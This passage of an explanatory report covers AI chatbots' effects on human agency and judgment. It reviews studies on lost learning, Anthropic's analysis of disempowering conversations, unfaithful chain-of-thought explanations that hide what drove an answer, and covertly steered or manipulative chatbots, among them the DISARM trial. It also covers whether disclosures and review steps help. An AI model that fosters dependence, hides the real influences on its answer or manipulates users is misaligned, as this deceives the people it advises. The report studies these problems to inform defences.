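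Randomised experiments are better at isolating the effect of AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the others while practising maths, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Liu and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4 designed to support learning reduced this harm.

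Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, people practised fractions with or without GPT-5, and those using it then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, the GPT-5 group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

But the first experiment exaggerated the gap because it excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed far more of the people working without AI, since anyone with the assistant could copy the answers. The second experiment instead selected people by a test taken before the practice began. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

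How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly took answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who ignored the assistant solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose their own approach, so part of this gap may reflect motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Making help cheaper led people to request more of it, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone, though they too had chosen whether to ask for help.

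These experiments show that people learn less from practice when something else does the work. They don't show that adults lose skills they already have. Pay in Liu and colleagues' experiments also didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist, and performance on fraction problems is weak evidence about judgement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analogy between relying on chatbots for reasoning and relying on GPS for directions, but it calls for long-term studies of whether delegation leaves people able to deliberate. Nobody has yet spent several years following people who take single answers about money or health, then tested how well they decide alone.

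### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for loss of agency in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used software to process the conversations, so they saw only summaries of groups of conversations.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion:

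- **Beliefs.** The model could give the user a false picture of reality. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Values.** The user hands moral judgements to the model. A severe case is someone who systematically lets it decide what is right.
- **Actions.** The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values. In a severe case, she does so across many parts of her life.

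Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day involving beliefs alone. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at 8% or more. It was about 1.2% in business and finance, the category closest to Ruth's question.

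Chatbots most often distorted beliefs by agreeing emphatically with the user. They most often distorted actions by writing complete scripts, such as messages to a partner, which people appeared to send unchanged. Some users came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me"; they no longer felt that the action was their own. The software found signs that people had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

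Among conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential to weaken users' agency got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. It was above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. So people can be satisfied while losing control over outcomes, and asking whether they feel in charge is a poor way to measure how much control they have.

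Training a model directly on such ratings could teach it to encourage dependence. But when Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to weaken human agency grew between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within those topics. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, so that other conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

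Transcripts can't show what Ruth would have believed or done without the chatbot, or whether she asked a friend before acting. The analysis treated each conversation separately, so it can't show a habit forming over months. The severity ratings are also rough. Another Claude model made them, and although over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

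The study also isn't mainly about single answers, since many of the severe cases involved dozens or hundreds of messages, with people returning each time for the next instruction. Anthropic stresses that these users asked for what they got and usually accepted it with little resistance, so they gave up control voluntarily. That fairly describes someone who requests a script for a difficult message, but it fits less well when the model has confirmed a false belief, because a person can't knowingly give up an accurate view of the world.

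Asking for direction is not in itself a loss of control. Patients defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people can reasonably defer to an authority. Ruth could hand her pension decision to a chatbot and still get what she wants if it has the details of her circumstances and recommends a cheap fund. Whether she has lost control depends on whether the result fits her goals, which may not appear in the transcript.

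### Overwhelmed or steered

If Ruth gives up the chatbot to protect her agency, she still has twelve funds to compare. Koralus presents this as a dilemma. As people face more choices with higher stakes, they may become unable to act effectively without help. But if they accept help from systems that frame their choices, they may stop acting on their own priorities. He thinks each loss makes the other worse, since autonomy is useless to people who can't act effectively, and acting effectively is empty if it serves someone else's priorities.

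Koralus thinks that telling AI to look after people's well-being repeats the mistake of nudging, because someone else's view of what is good for people would still guide how the AI steers them. He proposes instead to build AI that helps people inquire for themselves.

An assistant can help people with complexity without steering them much. BallotBot, for example, made a long document manageable without detectably changing how people voted. The risk to agency seems greatest when people can't see where an answer came from, get no feedback on whether it was right, and know too little to object. Ruth's pension question meets all three conditions, while a request to fix a spreadsheet may meet none.

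Competition may still leave people little choice about using such tools. Koralus warns that people who refuse them may lose faith in their own abilities if their rivals use the tools. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work doesn't reflect their human members' values. They connect this to "gradual disempowerment", a scenario in which AI displaces people from the economy and culture until humanity can no longer steer either. Experiments on individual users can't test that scenario, but something similar could happen on a small scale. If Ruth's colleagues send clients a chatbot's advice in half the time it takes her to write her own, she may have to do the same, even when she would have advised something else.

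## What is hidden from the user, and does disclosure help?

If Ruth has to rely on a chatbot, knowing what shaped its advice could help her judge it better. Disclosure is an easy remedy, since a company can add a warning or a label without changing the model. But several different things are hidden from users, and a company may reveal one without revealing the rest.

### Four things Ruth can't see

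1. How the model computed the answer. Nobody fully knows this, including the company that trained it. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can trace parts of the calculation, but Ruth can't, and neither can the operator if it rents the model from someone else.
2. What the system prompt told the model. The operator knows this exactly and could publish it, as xAI promised to do for Grok after the "white genocide" replies. Ruth couldn't check that the published prompt was the one in use, so an auditor or regulator with access to the operator's systems would have to confirm it.
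3. Who gains from the answer. Commissions and partnerships are set out in contracts, not in the model, so no amount of research on the model would reveal them. The operator could tell Ruth, or a regulator could demand the contracts.
4. What the model would have said otherwise, for example if she had worded the question differently or the fund had had another name. The company can find out by asking many versions of the question. So can anyone else with access to the chatbot and some patience.

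In the paid fund example, the operator could disclose the instruction and the commission today. Disclosure is harder in the familiar fund example, because there is no instruction or commission to disclose, and the company may not know about the slant until somebody tests for it. A duty to reveal what the company knows would not cover a slant it hasn't discovered.

Web search adds another hidden step. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) note in *Search Engines in the AI Era* that an AI search tool combines two opaque systems, a search engine and a language model. They watched 21 people with technical expertise use such tools, and 19 complained of one-sided answers to questions about public debates. The questions were also one-sided, such as why zoos should not exist, so some of the slant came from the wording. One participant noticed that an answer had simply conformed to the question, although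 the pages it cited discussed both sides. The citations at least made it possible to notice what the answer had left out.

### Why the model's own reasons aren't enough

Ruth could ask the chatbot for its reasons. Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reports what caused the answer, and they test this by introducing a known cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a suggested answer to a prompt, such as "the answer is C", and asked the model to justify its choice. Models usually chose the suggested answer and gave arguments for it. Their justifications almost never mentioned the suggestion's influence, even though the models would often have chosen differently without it.

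Newer "reasoning" models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps towards the answer, before they reply. Their accounts of how they reached an answer are more faithful than other models', but they still often leave out what influenced it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a reply as faithful when information travels from the prompt to the written reasoning and from there to the answer. If something in the prompt drives the answer directly and the written reasoning doesn't affect it, the reply is unfaithful. In the case of the paid fund, the operator's instruction could determine which fund the model names, and the model would then write about diversification.

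*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The invention was visible in the traced calculations but not in the text the model wrote.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A model produces an explanation the same way it produces an answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. If so, asking Ruth's chatbot for its reasons gets her more generated text that doesn't show how it reached its answer. The paper also argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit such explanations, and notes that just asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse.

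*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, finds that a model's explanations help an observer predict what it will do with similar questions. This is compatible with the hint experiments. If Ruth's chatbot says that it prefers low charges, she may correctly predict that it would drop a fund whose charges went up, even though the explanation leaves out the commission.

How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer also depends on the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which the effect was larger on problems that needed more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. Naming a pension fund needs very little computation, so the written reasons may have little effect on the choice.

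It is more useful to ask the chatbot what would have changed its answer, because someone can check the reply. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model for an edit to the input that would reverse its decision, then makes the edit to see whether the decision changes. If Ruth's chatbot says it would have picked another fund had the charges been higher, she can ask again with higher charges.

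### Changing only the name

An outsider can look for a slant without asking the model to explain anything. Suppose a consumer group invents two funds that differ only in their charges, 0.2% and 1.2% a year. It asks the chatbot 200 times which one to choose, calling the cheap fund Northgate and the expensive one Harbour. Then it swaps the names and asks another 200 times. In each set it lists the cheap fund first half the time, so that the order can't explain the result. These are imaginary results:

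| Cheap fund's name | Expensive fund's name | Chatbot recommended the cheap fund |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate | Harbour | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Harbour | Northgate | 110 of 200 (55%) |

If the names made no difference, the two percentages would be about the same. The gap is 40 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.038

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 32 to 48 points. Chance can't plausibly account for that.

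About 52% of people who asked once under each pair of names would get the cheap fund both times (0.95 × 0.55) and conclude that the chatbot was fair.

The same data can test the chatbot's explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) records whether a change to the prompt altered the decision in each case, and whether the explanation mentions the change. The score is the correlation between the two across many cases. It is 1 if the model mentions the change exactly when the change altered the decision.

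Suppose that swapping the names changes the recommendation in 40 of 100 pairs of questions, and that the explanation gives the fund company's name as a reason in 12 of those 40 and in 18 of the other 60. The rate is 30% in both groups, so the correlation is zero, and Ruth could not tell from the explanation whether the name had mattered. The paper then rewards models in training when their explanations match what influenced them, so that they learn to mention those influences.

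A political version of the test replaces the fund companies with parties. The tester describes one tax proposal, attributes it first to one party and then to the other, and compares the replies. Real names complicate both versions because they carry relevant information. It is appropriate for a model to rate a fund company lower for a record of fines, and a party's record may be relevant to whether it would carry out a proposal. A difference between the replies for real names is therefore a reason to investigate, and it is more suspicious if no fact about the companies or parties could justify it.

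The test shows that the answers are slanted, but not why. To narrow down the cause, the consumer group could ask the underlying model the same questions without the operator's system prompt, if its developer sells access. If the preference for Northgate disappears, it probably came from the operator's instructions or search tools. If it remains, it probably came from training. Neither result shows whether anyone was paid. Operators could also treat obvious test questions differently from real ones, so testers should word theirs as ordinary customers would.

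### A warning that the AI may be wrong

Adding a warning takes less work than testing. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, Science Advances, March 2026) provides the most discouraging evidence on warnings. It describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on a disputed question, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

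In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept one by pressing the tab key. A third group instead read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% of them who accepted no suggestions shifted towards it. The list had a weaker effect.

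In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 wrote the suggestions. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, but not in the control group.

About three quarters of the people who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and Dolan reports that most completely rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. Telling people about the bias didn't reduce the shift, although the researchers had expected a warning to help because most people hadn't noticed the influence. They warned some people before the task and told others straight afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, the senior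 researcher, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Unlike the reply Ruth got, autocomplete puts words into a person's own essay. Williams-Ceci suggests several ways this could change opinions. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall. A warning about the source might not prevent any of these, since by then the argument feels like the writer's own.

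Warnings worked better when people could see the right answer for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) again used their tissue samples and an AI that always got one tricky kind wrong. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some got no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, tested a general notice that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In all three experiments, people later worked without the AI.

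The table shows how many of the tricky samples people misjudged. For the second experiment, the figures average two versions of the task.

| | Warned | Not warned | Never had the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with the AI | 13% | 29% | – |
| Experiment 1, afterwards | 7% | 19% | – |
| Experiment 2, with the AI | 17% | 30% | – |
| Experiment 2, afterwards | 14% | 28% | – |
| Experiment 3, with the AI | 32% | 35% | 4% |
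| Experiment 3, afterwards | 15% | 24% | 6% |

The first two experiments are encouraging, but the evidence is weak for Vicente and Matute's conclusion that companies should state an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Students who read "80% correct" misjudged 20% of the tricky samples while using the AI, and the difference between them and those who read "20% wrong" could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and warned people still made eight times as many errors as people who worked without the AI. Vicente and Matute think the warning helped once the AI was off, because the warned group then no longer made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI's help, while the unwarned group still did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that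 the warning helped.

People can also know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still follow its bad advice. In the first experiment, the students who got no figure guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. Their guess was closer to the true rate of 17% than those of the other two groups, but they followed the AI's bad advice most often.

### A label that says "made by AI"

A label is weaker than a warning because it gives only the source of a text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved support by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people who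 saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's support moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

Conversations seem to work similarly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought it was a person. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments with faces, the label did matter, but it made people more willing to defer to their partner, not more careful.

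Labels may still be worth having for other reasons, such as preventing fraud or letting people avoid machine-written text. But they can't do much for Ruth, who opened a chatbot and already knows that a machine wrote what she is reading.

### A warning about which way it leans

DiGiuseppe and Robison's own experiment tested a more pointed warning. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without deceiving them.

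Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants were shown no disclosure. Another quarter read a general notice that AI can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their political side, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. Half of this last group also read about political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

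Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 with the shorter partisan warning, and by 0.86 with the longer one. The longer warning thus reduced the AI's influence by 28%. Both partisan warnings had significantly more effect than the general notice. Among people who had held their mistaken belief strongly, 34% reversed it without a warning and 22% with the longer one.

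People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more. The extra effort mostly helped them hold on to a mistake, though it could look like the deliberation that disclosure ought to encourage. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret the behavior as partisan loyalty leading people to look for reasons to keep their existing view.

The warnings were also selective. Altman had given money to both sides, but each group read only about his donations to the side it disliked. Nobody had shown that the model's answers about rent control leaned towards a party. A disclosure can therefore be accurate and still steer people, just as a description of a pension fund can if it omits the charges. An independent measurement of slant would be harder to misuse, but the experiment didn't test one.

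### Pointing out tactics as they happen

The largest effect comes from a trial that told people what the chatbot was doing as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday subject. As in the earlier experiments with hidden incentives, the model secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, for instance that they should take high risks with their money.

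About half of them used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the type of pressure in that reply. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic. When they clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, such as flattery, and explained how it might influence them and which hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

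People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less, even though they had read three replies before the first notice. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0.

Most of them didn't confront the chatbot. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. They more often disputed a claim or asked for something specific. People who didn't resist tended to move further towards the harmful belief, but they may already have been easier to persuade.

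DISARM's main weakness is that it didn't have to detect anything, because the interface took the tactic and the hidden aim from a plan the chatbot made before writing each reply. No dishonest operator would supply such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately about 100 replies, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that existing detectors reveal little about who has changed their mind.

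This chatbot also used recognisable tactics, whereas the paid recommendation to Ruth could be a calm and accurate paragraph. DISARM revealed both the chatbot's tactics and its hidden aim, so the trial can't separate the effect of learning how the chatbot was persuading people from the effect of learning why. The reason would matter more to Ruth. A note could disclose that the operator earns a commission on this fund, which she couldn't learn by analysing the wording.

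Even disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research on human advisers in which people who learned of a conflict gave biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The pressure may be weaker with a chatbot, since Ruth has no adviser to offend by going elsewhere.

### Why some disclosures work better than others

These experiments differ in too many ways for any comparison to settle what makes disclosure work, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

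Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings have to appear in the moment, next to the biased text, to work. DISARM's success is consistent with that. But the partisan warnings came before the conversation and still had an effect, as did the notices in the first two tissue experiments, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

A more important difference may be whether people can act on the warning. Someone looking at a tissue sample can count the dark cells and overrule the AI, but someone writing about the death penalty has no correct answer to compare with the suggestion, and can't tell from "be careful" how far to correct or in which direction. The partisan warnings and DISARM both gave a direction. A notice that Ruth's chatbot can make mistakes is more like the warning in the autocomplete study. If she were told instead that it favours funds with high charges, she would know what to look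 up.

Motive probably matters as well. Participants told that the chatbot opposed their party had a reason to resist its arguments, good or bad. This makes a partisan warning effective but also risky, because it can make people suspicious of correct answers too.

A warning is useful only if it reduces people's reliance on bad answers more than on good ones. Suppose nine in ten of a chatbot's answers are good, and rejecting a good one does as much harm as accepting a bad one. A warning that reduced reliance on all answers equally would then do nine times as much harm as good.

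The experiments give only partial evidence on whether disclosure makes people distrust good advice. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, information about errors didn't harm people's performance on samples where the AI was right, but those people could see for themselves that it was right. Vicente and Matute also cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings weakened corrections that most economists would endorse. Smith and colleagues didn't test an honest chatbot, so their trial can't show whether DISARM would make people suspicious of good advice. Their participants' trust in AI assistants in general fell once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, with or without the disclosures.

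A better trial would give people a mixture of sound and slanted answers and label only some of them as slanted. Some labels would be wrong, as they would be in real use. The trial would count how often people accept slanted answers and how often they reject sound ones. People may come to treat an unlabelled answer as safe, in which case a detector that fails to flag the paid fund would make Ruth more likely to accept it.

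### What EU law makes companies disclose

European law has mostly chosen the label. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and it has four main requirements:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The information must be clear and arrive no later than the first interaction.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that machines can detect. The amending regulation of July 2026 gave systems that were already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply.
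- Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions or sort them by biometric data must tell the people concerned.

Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

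These rules deal with impersonation and fakes. With Ruth, the operator satisfies Article 50 by displaying "You are chatting with an AI" at the top of the window. It doesn't have to reveal its system prompt, a commission, the slant of its model or the answers it might have given instead. Another part of the Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, but Ruth won't learn from it that one fund's name appears far more often than the rest. EU consumer law restricts hidden advertising and might apply to the paid fund, if anyone finds out about the payment.

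## Do alternatives and human review give people back the decision?

A warning leaves Ruth with the same single answer. Other remedies change what she has to do before her money goes to a fund. She might read several answers, weigh arguments for and against each fund, answer questions about herself, choose before she sees the chatbot's recommendation, or approve the recommendation afterwards. She is formally in charge in every case, but how much of the deciding she does varies greatly.

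### Reading several answers

In the simplest version, Ruth puts her question to three chatbots instead of one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of one AI adviser with several. In its first experiment, 260 people each judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. For each case, they answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right in 70% of cases.

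People with three advisers did slightly better than people with one on two of the three tasks. They got 74% of the income cases right, compared with 71% for those with one, and the medians for dating were 68% and 64%. People with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task.

How much people relied on the advice depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed with one another. The table covers cases where people had three advisers and initially disagreed with the majority of them.

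| | All three AIs agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Income: kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending: the same | 42% | 75% |
| Dating: the same | 32% | 65% |
| Income: switched to the right answer when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending: the same | 54% | 31% |
| Dating: the same | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI helped people keep a right answer, but it also made them slower to give up a wrong one. When five advisers split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve accuracy.

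Following a unanimous panel is reasonable if its members make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond one adviser's answer. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were small statistical models trained on different samples of the data, so they disagreed fairly often. Commercial chatbots tend to share a slant, so Ruth should read less into their agreement.

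She could also ask one chatbot for several funds, which usually gives more variety than repeating the question, but they might all charge 1.2%. A list helps her only if the funds differ in something that matters to her, such as charges or risk.

### Weighing arguments for and against

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) against systems that "recommend and defend", giving an answer and then reasons for it. He proposed "evaluative AI" instead. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, describe it as presenting evidence for and against each competing hypothesis without recommending one. If Ruth asked about the index fund, the chatbot would tell her that it has low charges and invests in many companies, but that its value can fall sharply in a bad year. It would do the same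 for any other fund she was considering, and she would choose between them.

Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea on 290 people in Britain in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups saw an AI's verdict, one by itself, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no verdict. The AI was right 70% of the time.

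Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a verdict took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a verdict. But the verdicts changed how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from skill. Let H be the share of real themes a person accepts and F the share of false ones. Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. Then

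skill: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a d′ of about 1 and a c of 0. Someone who accepts 84% and 50% also has a d′ of about 1, but a c of about −0.5. If half the themes are real, both are right about two thirds of the time, but the second person accepts themes more readily.

Compared with people working alone, the threshold was 0.19 lower for those who saw a verdict, 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those who could explore other interpretations as well. For people who saw no verdict, it was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but didn't prevent this shift.

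The result for people who had both a verdict and the tools is the most useful for Ruth, because their situation resembles a recommended fund with a link to the other eleven. Being able to explore didn't cancel the verdict's effect. But a lower threshold for saying yes isn't necessarily worse, since people working alone were reluctant to say yes and the AI's verdicts left overall accuracy about the same. The shift matters when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Accepting a bad pension fund is usually worse than passing over one of several good ones, so Ruth has reason to want a high threshold.

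### Hints and questions

A chatbot can also prompt people to look for alternatives themselves. Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, analysed results from 282 people in Japan who used a chatbot to form opinions on policies such as a carbon tax or charging for ambulances. One version only answered questions, and another added one line each from a supporter and an opponent. The "suggestive" version mentioned that some people would be in favour and others against, without saying why. In Ruth's case, a suggestive chatbot might end its reply by saying that some savers close to retirement would have a reason to avoid this fund, without giving the reason.

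People with the suggestive chatbot spent 680 seconds on each task and asked 4.3 questions, compared with 567 seconds and 3.6 questions for those with the plain one. Their written opinions covered 47.0% of the perspectives that the researchers had collected on each topic, compared with 42.1%. The version that stated both views did not differ significantly from the plain one on these measures, but its users covered 47.1% of the perspectives on average and finished in 532 seconds. The hints made people work longer, but these results are only weak evidence that hints broaden people's thinking more than stating both views does.

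Hints also raise ethical problems. Yamamoto took the idea from cliffhangers in television series, which rely on people's urge to finish what they have started. A hint is therefore a nudge, and a company that profits from long conversations could use it to prolong them. And if a chatbot has information about why Ruth should avoid a fund, it ought to tell her rather than hint at it.

Questions about Ruth herself are easier to defend. Koralus argues that AI should question people the way Socrates did. Ruth's chatbot could ask when she expects to retire, or whether she could sit through a year in which her fund lost 30%. Her answers would give it information it needs, which a longer list of funds would not. But Koralus's argument is philosophical, and the Behavioural Insights Team's question-only chatbot did not significantly reduce people's mistakes about the hotel or the taxi route. Questions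 can also steer people, as "Are you comfortable missing out on growth?" points them towards a riskier fund.

In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) added general prompts to an AI search tool. They asked 146 Americans to research either a ban on social media for under-16s or the use of music during school exams. Some participants saw a new prompt every few minutes, for example to open a source, ask a follow-up question or consider a missing perspective.

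People who saw the prompts were more confident in their final opinions. They also asked a wider range of questions on the music topic, but not on the social media topic, and no other measure of how they searched changed significantly. With so many measures, a difference on one topic could easily be due to chance. People opened fewer than three sources on average, with or without the prompts. The extra confidence is an improvement only if they had also learned more, and Singh and colleagues have not yet reported the results of their learning test.

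### Deciding before seeing the answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to stop themselves from accepting the first plausible answer. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied them to AI advice, for instance by making people decide for themselves before seeing the advice. They found that such steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people often disliked the most effective ones, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

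The closest experiment to Ruth's decision used this order. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. Participants next saw one of two AI recommendations beside their own choice, and then could revise their choice. The cautious recommendation put 5% of the money in one very-high-risk product, and the aggressive one put 30% there. A small bonus depended on how the chosen portfolio did in a simulation.

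The measure of influence scores each portfolio from 0, the cautious recommendation, to 1, the aggressive one. The average scores of the two groups, each given one of these recommendations, ended 0.37 apart. The gap would have been about 0 if people had ignored the advice and 1 if they had copied it. About 81% of people changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

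So people who had already chosen kept a good deal of their own judgement, but the advice still had a large effect on how much risk they took. Everyone chose before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed it more if they had seen it at the start. In the experiments with tissue samples, practising alone beforehand did not protect people once they saw the AI's advice.

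Sticking with one's first choice isn't always wise either. 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio offered a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, and only 3% were right. If Ruth writes down a bad choice before she sees good advice, she may defend that choice.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on a longer task. They gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for a piece of office writing, and planted errors in three of the five drafts. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step in it changed, some did both, and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the what-if group accepted the most. Overreliance differed significantly only between these two groups, so neither exercise clearly beat having no exercise. In an analysis that adjusted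 for differences between participants, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate reviews than no exercise.

People nevertheless rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its users could pick the wrong one. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites findings that cognitive forcing can make overreliance worse in some settings, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. If Ruth had to do an exercise every time she asked about a ringtone or a recipe, she would probably be clicking through without reading by the time she asked about her pension.

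### What the extra work costs, and when one answer is better

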